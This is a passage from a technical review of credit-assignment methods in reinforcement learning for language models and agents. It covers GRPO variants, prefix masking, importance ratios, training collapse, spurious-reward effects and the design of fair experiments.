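The rule barely changes groups where most attempts fail, but it multiplies the weight of a success by eight where failures are rare. Taken literally, it also gives +3 to every attempt in a group where all attempts succeed, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. R3L therefore keeps training the model to imitate its successes on tasks that it has nearly mastered. The rule would also give +3 to every attempt where all attempts fail, but the software presumably prevents this.

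Shi and colleagues varied α with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| α | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | GSM8K | MATH500 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.375 | 0.732 | 0.414 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.650 | 0.382 | 0.718 | 0.420 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 | 0.721 | 0.424 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.366 | 0.671 | 0.372 | 0.145 |
| 7 | 0.942 | 0.614 | 0.353 | 0.717 | 0.404 | 0.132 |

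An α of 3 is best on three of the six tasks, and larger values hurt on most of them. With α at 1 (first row), the only success in a group of eight gets +1 instead of +2.65, so the failures together have 2.65 times its weight. Shi and colleagues' theory implies that this is dangerous on hard tasks. Yet the scores are within 0.016 of those for α = 3, and on ALFWorld and GSM8K they are well above the 0.881 and 0.685 that R3L scored without the amplification rule. The rule may help mainly by reinforcing successes in groups where most attempts succeed.

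### Training on stale attempts

Developers often let an older copy of the model generate the attempts, because this keeps more of the hardware busy. Shi and colleagues tested how well each method works with an outdated copy by refreshing it every 1, 5, 10 or 20 updates. They compared GRPO, GRPO with amplification, R3L and OPMD, another group-based method. An asterisk marks a run that collapsed, and the score shown is its best before the collapse.

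| Task and method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, OPMD | 0.835 | 0.357* | 0.257* | 0.341* |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.389* | 0.742 |
| GRPO with amplification | 0.807 | 0.864 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| WebShop, OPMD | 0.561 | 0.619 | 0.518* | 0.460* |
| GRPO | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| GRPO with amplification | 0.648 | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.622 |
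| R3L | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.657 |

The one GRPO run that collapsed peaked at 0.389, much like the run in the plot. GRPO got its best ALFWorld score at twice that delay, so the collapse was at least partly due to chance. In mathematics, OPMD collapsed at every delay and GRPO at none.

GRPO with amplification never collapsed in these tests, even though it has no mask and no retries. The mask is therefore not necessary for stability, although the comparison is limited because plain GRPO collapsed only once.

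Amplification may help with stale data because updates that raise a token's probability behave differently from updates that lower it. The more confident the model is in a token, the smaller the update, so upward updates shrink as the token approaches certainty, while downward updates grow as it becomes rarer. With fresh attempts, the downward updates are limited because a rare token seldom appears, but training on a stale batch can keep penalizing a token that the model has already stopped writing.

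### The size of a suffix-only update

A mask on the prefix can itself affect stability, through the division by length. Samanta and colleagues measure the push on token t of answer i as

$$g_{i,t}=\frac{|\hat A_i|}{T_i}\,\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid\cdot)\bigr)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the update. In SRPO's continuations, T covers only the suffix. Suppose each of the four lines in the baker's problem has ten tokens, and SRPO resets an answer to the start of the last line. If three of the four continuations succeed, the one that fails has an advantage of −1.73. A token to which the model gave 25% probability then gets a push of 0.13. In a full answer of forty tokens with the same advantage, it would get 0.03.

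The factor of four is harmless here, but a reset 20 tokens before the end of a 2,000-token answer would multiply each token's gradient by 100. The effective learning rate is therefore highest for decisions near the end. SRPO limits the risk by making a single update on fresh continuations. Samanta and colleagues also tried adding PPO's clipping, but it did not help, which is unsurprising if the probability ratios are all 1.

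R3L divides by the length of the whole attempt, including the masked part. Each remaining token gets the same size of update as it would without the mask, but an attempt with a late error counts for less overall. SRPO gives equal weight to each continuation, while R3L gives equal weight to each token of equally long attempts, and neither choice is clearly right.

R3L's guided retries raise a different problem, because they produce some of the largest pushes in the batch. In the armchair example, removing the guidance lowers an action's probability from 60% to 2%, which raises the factor in the formula from 0.40 to 0.98. Amplification can also triple the advantage. In a failed retry the push is downward, and R3L has no clipping to stop it.

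Masking the prefix also doesn't keep it from changing, because training on the suffix changes the parameters that produce both. If the prefix drifts, the model may be training on suffixes for prefixes it no longer writes, and this won't show up in the importance ratios of the suffix tokens. A KL penalty would counter the drift, but R3L and SRPO both leave it out. SRPO's full attempts correct the model if it starts to choose worse prefixes. In R3L's ALFWorld run, the low KL divergence suggests that drift was not a problem.

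### Importance ratios for the whole prefix

Several papers from 2026 try to account for this kind of drift in GRPO-style training on stale answers. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the correct weight for token t, which is the product of all the ratios up to and including that token:

$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid o_{<i})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid o_{<i})}$$

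The last factor corrects for the token choice, and the others correct for how often the current model reaches that point. PPO and GRPO use only the last factor.

Even the full product of ratios is exact only if the advantage measures success under the current model. In practice, the final reward also depends on the text after token t, which an older version of the model generated, so a complete correction would also need the ratios for those tokens.

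The product is hard to use because it becomes extreme in long answers. If every token's ratio is 0.98, well within the usual clipping limits, the product after 200 tokens is 0.018. Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, replaces the earlier factors with the smallest of them and multiplies it by the token's own ratio. PNPO, the method in *Reusing Rollouts under Policy Lag* (2026), uses the geometric mean of the ratios along the prefix. The two substitutes respond to different kinds of drift:

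| Ratios so far | Product | MinPRO | PNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token at 0.02, then 99 at 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 200 tokens at 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

MinPRO detects a single token that the current model would almost never choose, but it misses gradual drift. The geometric mean largely misses both. MinPRO's smallest ratio also never rises as an answer gets longer, so later tokens tend to receive less weight. MinPRO therefore reduces the length bias of the product but does not remove it, although Lei and colleagues say that their method avoids this bias.

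They tested MinPRO on mathematics, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens and 16 updates per batch. To make the data staler, they stored each batch for several batches' worth of updates before using it. These are average scores over seven benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Method | 0 to 15 updates old | 32 to 47 updates old | 64 to 79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
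| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

MinPRO beats GRPO by 13 points in the middle column, but most of that gap doesn't come from the prefix. GRPO's clipping drops tokens from the update, while CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, caps large ratios and keeps every token. MinPRO has the same limits as CISPO but also uses the smallest earlier ratio, so the fair comparison is with CISPO, which it beats by 0.6, 2.6 and 1.7 points. With data 256 to 271 updates old, MinPRO still scored 57.2.

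In a further test with data 64 to 79 updates old, the geometric mean scored 57.3 and the full product 52.7. An unbiased correction can be so noisy that a cruder one works better. The full product is the theoretically correct weight, but it did worse than CISPO, which ignores the prefix.

The scores also don't reflect all of the instability, because Lei and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average on the benchmarks themselves. In their training curves, CISPO's reward drops abruptly and its entropy explodes even without added delay, but its score in the table is 58.7.

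*Reusing Rollouts under Policy Lag* tests how often a trainer can reuse a batch. With one pass over each batch, PNPO did not consistently beat GSPO, which uses one geometric mean for the whole answer. With four passes, PNPO led by 3.0 points, though that figure averages the best score on each of three benchmarks, even if those scores came at different times. With 2,400 updates in each run, four passes over 150 batches gave about the same final score as one pass over 600 (49.66 compared with 49.56) but needed only a quarter of the generated text.

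*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that a trainer making only about four updates per batch could do without the ratio and save the memory and computation it requires. The first column of Lei and colleagues' table makes this plausible, since five quite different ways of using the ratio score within 1.5 points of each other when the data is nearly fresh.

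### Tighter limits at the beginning

A change to an early token affects the context of everything after it. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a limit on the error that GRPO-style objectives make when they ignore how an update changes the rest of the answer:

$$|\Delta|\le 4\,\xi\,\bar\ell\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\,u_t$$

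T is the length of the answer, ξ is the largest possible reward, u is the average divergence between the old and new models at token t, and ℓ̄ is the largest divergence allowed at any token. Divergence is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, a change at the first token counts 9,999 times as much as a change at the second-to-last.

Mao and colleagues' method, CPPO, is unrelated to the earlier method of that name that drops answers. It allows less divergence at early tokens than at late ones. It also limits the weighted average divergence over the prefix, so a prefix that has already changed a lot leaves less room for further changes. Both limits block only updates that would move a token further from the old model. With otherwise matched settings, CPPO had the best average score on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions at each model size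 tested.

The formula justifies the form of their rule better than it justifies how strict the rule is. If every token may change by 0.01, the formula allows an error of up to 20,000 in a 10,000-token answer, while the reward is at most 1. This bound is a worst case, and the error in real training is evidently much smaller.

Masking the prefix resembles an extreme version of this rule, with a limit of zero before the branch point and no limit after it. A small positive limit still lets the model learn which openings work. This matters because Sun and colleagues got large gains from training only the openings of answers, where a change can help or harm the most.

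### The echo trap

Agents can also collapse by repeating themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen models on three simple games and on WebShop. Each attempt had up to five turns and received one total reward. In a game of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, the models' reasoning was varied in early attempts but later repeated a fixed wording. The researchers call this the echo trap, because the model keeps training on its own repetitions.

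In some games, a drop in the spread of rewards within a group gave early warning of collapse. In the grid game Frozen Lake, trained with PPO, the spread dropped at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In the choice game, the spread reached its low at about step 70 and the reward peaked at step 120. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. Once the gradient norm spiked, recovery was unlikely.

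A shrinking spread is an ambiguous signal, because the spread also shrinks when every attempt succeeds. In Frozen Lake, it dropped when performance was close to its best. Entropy is ambiguous too. The trap usually lowers it, but when GRPO collapsed in the choice game and Sokoban, entropy rose rapidly or erratically.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the danger. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for a badly formatted reply. If all sixteen attempts in a group succeed but one has a format error, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had failed the task. As differences in success disappear, trivial differences come to dominate the update.

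Their main remedy is to train only on the tasks with the widest spread of rewards. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. The filter helped GRPO only modestly. It changes which tasks the model trains on, but not how credit is assigned within each attempt.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) studies a related failure called template collapse, in which the model's reasoning no longer depends much on the particular task. The spread of rewards was again a better guide than entropy. The spread had a correlation of 0.63 with task reward and only −0.14 with entropy, so a trainer who watches entropy alone could miss the problem. When the spread is small, the task gradient is weak, and penalties such as the KL term influence the model more.

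Other researchers attribute instability to particular turns. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes SimpleTIR, which discards every attempt that contains a void turn, meaning a turn with neither a complete tool call nor an answer. This stabilizes training but also discards the valid turns in those attempts.

### Correct searches in wrong answers

The most direct link between collapse and valid prefixes comes from *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, which trains Qwen models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps. The paper divides a run with a 3-billion-parameter model into three phases. At first, the reward rose but the probability of correct answers hardly changed. From about step 60 to step 120, the reward kept rising while the probability of correct answers fell slowly. After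 that, this probability fell sharply, the gradient exploded and the reward collapsed. Deng and colleagues had already seen the probability of correct answers stagnate or fall in single-turn mathematics, and named this lazy likelihood displacement.

The researchers counted a wrong answer's first search as correct if it returned the same documents as the first search of a right answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a correct search. Over the same period, the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the action after it. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while the length of the answers and the number of searches stayed nearly constant.

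The paper concludes that penalties on correct searches contribute to a feedback loop in which lower probabilities make the updates larger, and larger updates lower the probabilities further. The curves are consistent with this but don't establish it. The share of correct first searches kept rising while the probability of the exact queries fell, so for a long time the model was probably spreading its searches over more wordings rather than forgetting how to search. The text returned by the search engine also contributes to the drop in probability. It differs from what the model would write, and each additional round of search lowered the probability of the model's next actions.

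The paper's remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an action loses probability:

$$L=\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_k\Delta_k>0\Big]\;\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_k),\qquad \Delta_k=\log\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_k\mid\cdot)-\log\pi_\theta(o_k\mid\cdot)$$

The sums cover the tokens of one action, such as a search query. If the action as a whole has become less likely, the penalty applies to the tokens that caused the drop. Without the penalty, training of a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable for at least 500 steps.

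The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

| Model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B base | 0.312 | 0.303 | 0.360 |
| Qwen 3B instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 7B base | 0.350 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| Qwen 7B instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.483 |

The paper's headline gain of 45% is for the 3-billion-parameter base model and depends on a further change that encourages more searches, which raised the model's score to 0.440.

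LLDS protects only attempts whose advantage is zero or positive. A correct search in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer still gets the full penalty, and LLDS helps it only indirectly, by keeping the probability of similar searches in correct attempts from falling. Training was still stable, so a trainer can prevent collapse without removing penalties on valid prefixes, even though those penalties may contribute to it.

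### What developers do at scale

DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers at once and splits it into smaller batches for successive updates, so the later updates use text written by an earlier version of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of its later models, describes a rule that skips an entire answer if it has a negative advantage and the current model has diverged too far from the version that wrote it. The divergence is calculated from the probabilities that the generating software returned, so it also includes differences between that software and the training software.

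DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. DeepSeek reports that the rule improved stability in some training set-ups that were otherwise unstable. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it comes from a much larger system than R3L's.

DeepSeek's rule is related to PNPO's prefix ratios. When estimated from a single answer, the divergence is the average drop in log-probability per token, which is the negative logarithm of PNPO's geometric mean at the last token. DeepSeek uses the divergence to decide whether to keep or drop a whole failed answer, while PNPO uses the geometric mean at each position as a weight.

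Skipping a stale failure means that neither its valid prefix nor its mistake is penalized. It also unbalances the group. In the baker's problem, if the update skips B, the three correct lines that A and B share get A's +1 with nothing to offset it. This helps when the shared lines are correct, but the rule would also reinforce a shared bad opening.

DeepSeek-V3.2 builds directly on GRPO, which assigns credit to whole trajectories. So do the experiments by Mao and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, and by Lei and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), on an agent that plans and writes research reports, states explicitly that every token the model wrote gets the same normalized advantage. It masks only text the model didn't write, such as prompts and search results. All four change the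 reward or limit the update, and none gives the steps before a mistake a separate advantage. Apart from DeepSeek's report, these are research papers, and the companies may train their released models differently.

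## How far the published comparisons isolate credit assignment

Papers that introduce a new credit rule usually also sample extra continuations, add a judge or change the loss, and any of these could explain a higher score than GRPO's. Zhang's survey measures how often papers separate these causes. It screened 92 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, included 69, and audited 42 in full: 15 on reasoning, 23 wholly or partly on agents, and 4 on several agents working together. The 42 are not a random sample, so the counts describe only those papers.

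Two researchers, working independently, answered six yes-or-no questions about each of the 42 methods, such as whether it deals with hidden state. They agreed on 223 of 252 answers (88.5%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.54 to 0.91. These figures cover the classification of methods. Zhang gives none for the separate audit of what the papers report, which matters more here:

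| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores whole attempts | 40 |
| Ablation of the credit rule | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Added cost of the credit rule, as a number | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Of the 15 reasoning papers, 1 repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the other 27. Another seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which doesn't show how much training runs vary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, runs that differed only in random seed varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), on reinforcement learning for code, reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and about half a point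 or less for 32-billion-parameter models. For comparison, VPPO's gains over its fairest baseline were 1.0 to 1.5 points.

The 39 ablations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. For example, R3L's ablation isolates the effect of its mask, but that effect is smaller than the difference between similar runs in the same paper.

Zhang declines to rank the methods, and removed an earlier table of reported gains, because the papers differ too much in their base models, data, budgets, checkers and environment versions. On ALFWorld, for example, GRPO's score with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model differs between the GiGPO and R3L comparisons by more than GiGPO's whole gain.

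### When the effect of an action can be known

Zhang also sets out when an experiment can establish what an action contributed. For an action a in state z, the effect is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a]-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a']\,\big]$$

where q is the rule for choosing a replacement action a′. The value also depends on the protocol, meaning which policy continues afterwards, for how long, and how the checker scores the result. Zhang's first result is that if the experimenter restores the same state, tries both actions and continues both under the same protocol, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

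The last line of answer B in the baker's problem is 144 − 37 = 117. If the model gets this subtraction right three times in four, the effect of B's line is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 compared with a fresh attempt at the line, and −1 compared with the correct line. Both figures are right, so a paper that reports "credit" has to state which comparison it uses. When q is the model's own policy, Δ is the exact advantage in the policy gradient, which VinePPO estimates with its continuations. A score from a judge or a process reward model is only a proxy for that advantage until someone checks the score against real continuations.

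The second result concerns records of attempts that no one can rerun. Suppose a website exists in an old and a new version, each shown half the time. The agent sees which version it has from a screenshot, but the log keeps only text, which is identical for both. On the old version the agent clicks Submit, on the new one it clicks Save, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log:

| Version | Button clicked | Reward | Other button in world 1 | Other button in world 2 |
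|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Submit | 1 | Save would earn 1 | Save would earn 0 |
| New | Save | 1 | Submit would earn 0 | Submit would earn 1 |

In world 1, always clicking Save would succeed every time and always clicking Submit would succeed half the time, so the effect of Save over Submit is +½. In world 2, the effect is −½. Both worlds produce the same logs, so no calculation on the logs can recover even the sign of the effect. Restoring the new version and clicking Submit once would show which sign is correct.

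The example depends on the hidden version influencing the agent's choice. In ordinary training, the trainer has everything the model read. Once that text is fixed, the hidden state can't affect the model's choice, which is a random draw. Averages over many attempts then estimate the choice's effect correctly, so hidden state alone doesn't bias GRPO's average update. A comparison can be biased when it leaves out something the agent had read. GiGPO, for example, compares agents that reached the same page by different routes, and a route can influence both the next click and the chance of success.

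### Re-feeding text

Restarting generation from an earlier point is not quite exact, even for plain text. The software stores intermediate results for every token as the model writes. Feeding the text back in recomputes these results with the additions in a different order, so rounding changes the probabilities slightly. VinePPO and most related methods assume that this makes no difference.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested the assumption on grade-school problems, at tokens where the model's two best options were close. The credit for a token was the success rate of several continuations from that token minus the success rate of the same number from the runner-up. Matteson computed each estimate three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming from the stored results and once by re-feeding the text. The table shows how often an estimate's sign (positive, zero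 or negative) differed from the first pass, excluding tokens where all three estimates were zero.

| Model and continuations per option | Resumed again | Re-fed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 7B, 4, order of additions fixed | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the order of the additions caused the whole effect, at least in that setting. Most changes were to or from zero. In the first row, only 3.9% of the re-fed estimates switched between positive and negative, and the average shift was −0.011, which is within the margin of error of zero.

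These rates overstate the harm to training. The passes use identical seeds, so they agree until a rounding difference changes a token, after which the continuation is in effect a new random sample. A trainer draws only one set of samples, and its estimate is noisy however it restores the prefix. With four continuations per option and an even chance of success, the standard error of the difference between two options is 0.35. Re-feeding the prefix adds little to that error, and Matteson agrees that averages over many tokens are largely safe.

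Selecting tokens is riskier. When Matteson used four continuations and kept only tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, the re-fed and resumed selections shared 68% of their combined tokens, and two resumed selections shared 84%. With sixteen continuations, these figures rose to 90% and 96%. Training on "critical" tokens chosen from four continuations therefore means training partly on a random selection, even with perfect restoration.

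### Gains from random rewards

An experiment can also show a large gain when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Random rewards should average out to no update. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from them to clipping, which favors what the model already tends to do. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping blocks further increases once a token's probability has risen by a fifth. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, so clipping can only block decreases in its probability. This Qwen model often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, a habit associated with higher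 accuracy. Random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%.

Others blame the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 for 3.8%, which suggests that Qwen had seen the problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat format sharply lowers the Qwen base model's score, so part of an apparent gain is just recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B.

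Contamination can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo 2. They trained one checkpoint 16 times on the same saved answers, with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80%. A study that happened to do only that run could have reported a 66-point gain from random rewards.

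Most of the credit-assignment experiments used Qwen models, and many used MATH-500. Comparing a method with GRPO on the same model removes any gain the two share, but the method could still do better just by strengthening the model's existing tendencies faster, for instance by taking larger steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70% of the training labels were wrong. If a model improves that easily, its improvement is weak evidence that the credit went to the right tokens. SRPO's runs on OLMo and PrefixRL's on Llama are more informative on this point.

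### A higher ceiling or a faster start

Most comparisons also stop early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which design choices change the final performance and which only the speed of reaching it. They fitted the success rate R after compute C to the curve

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

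where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the rise is. Suppose two methods start at 0.20 with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 0.35 to 0.30. They draw level at 5,000, and at 16,000 the second leads by 0.54 to 0.48.

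Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that it made little difference whether they divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all. The type of loss did change the performance ceiling, and computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. But when they combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Even reversing the precision change made little difference to that model. Three repeats of the full recipe gave a margin of error of about 0.02.

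A mask that greatly improves a weak GRPO set-up might likewise add nothing to a strong one. Khatri and colleagues didn't test this, because all their versions give every token of an answer the same advantage. The existing credit assignment experiments can't settle the question either. SRPO's mathematics runs lasted about 25 batches, whereas the longest run in the scaling study took 7,400 steps.

Results also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models in about 240 runs. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, came last among the five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first among those tested at 7 billion. GRPO led at the smaller size, but Li didn't run it at the larger one. None of the 19 variants of DPO, which also learns from pairs, significantly beat the original over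 five seeds each. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), more elaborate algorithms beat GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but GRPO matched or passed them at 3 and 7 billion. R3L's ablation used a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Li also found a bug that made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. A reported spread of exactly zero across seeds may therefore indicate a similar bug.

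### A fair test of a prefix mask

Some recent papers already include the necessary controls. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) compared methods on software repair, giving each 48 GPU-hours per seed. Over three seeds, the method that used branches to assign credit had a success rate of 36.2%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO. It also beat a version that used the same branches only to find better attempts and then trained on those with GRPO, so better examples alone don't explain the gain.

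*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), which compares ways of distributing the same total credit over the same saved attempts by tool-using agents, gives less support for targeted updates. Concentrating credit on the steps visible to the checker worked no better than giving it to random turns, and both did worse than spreading it evenly. The visible steps aren't necessarily the ones that decide the result, so this doesn't rule out a mask based on the first error. But it is a reason to compare such a mask with both random and uniform credit.

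For a mask on the valid prefix, four versions would be enough:

| Version | Attempts | Tokens in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | full attempts only | all |
| Uniform with continuations | full attempts and continuations | all |
| Random mask | full attempts and continuations | all but a prefix of random length |
| Targeted mask | full attempts and continuations | all but the steps before the first error |

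Comparing the first two rows shows how much the continuations help, comparing the second and fourth shows how much the mask helps, and comparing the last two shows how much it helps to put the mask in the right place. SRPO's comparison with random resets can't replace this test, because both of its versions mask the prefix. The attempts in a group should have different prefixes and share one baseline, because the mask changes almost nothing when all the attempts continue from the same prefix.

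The random mask should hide as much text as the targeted one. The trainer can do this by shuffling the mask lengths among failed attempts at the same problem, much as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shuffles credit among searches at the same step. Each remaining token should also keep the weight it would have had without a mask. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) instead divides by the number of selected tokens, which multiplies each selected token's weight by five when the mask keeps a fifth of all tokens.

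The budget has to include every generated token, including the judge's output and discarded attempts. The uniform version uses its share for additional full attempts, as in the budget-matched GRPO baseline of *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Equal tokens don't guarantee equal compute. SRPO's steps took much longer than GRPO's for nearly the same amount of text, so the comparison should be run at equal tokens and again at equal GPU-hours. Runs should be long enough to show whether the curves are converging.

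Three seeds are enough only for large effects. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) ran its method and a baseline on the same three seeds and found gains of 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points. Although these gains are similar, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from 1.6 to 4.7. If the method and baseline each have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, and sharing seeds doesn't reduce the noise, it takes about eight pairs of runs to bring the 95% margin of error below one point. Zhang's checklist for future papers recommends, but doesn't require, at least three seeds or a confidence interval.

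The test also needs a second model family besides Qwen, problems written after the models' training data ends, and one run with random rewards, which *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a routine control. The trainer should choose checkpoints using problems outside the reported benchmark.

If the uniform version with continuations does as well as the masked versions, the gain comes from the continuations. If the random mask matches the targeted mask and both beat the uniform version, the benefit comes from updating fewer tokens, regardless of which tokens are correct. The results would show that sparing the valid steps helps only if the targeted mask beat both the random mask and the uniform version. Its lead should then be larger on attempts with longer valid prefixes.
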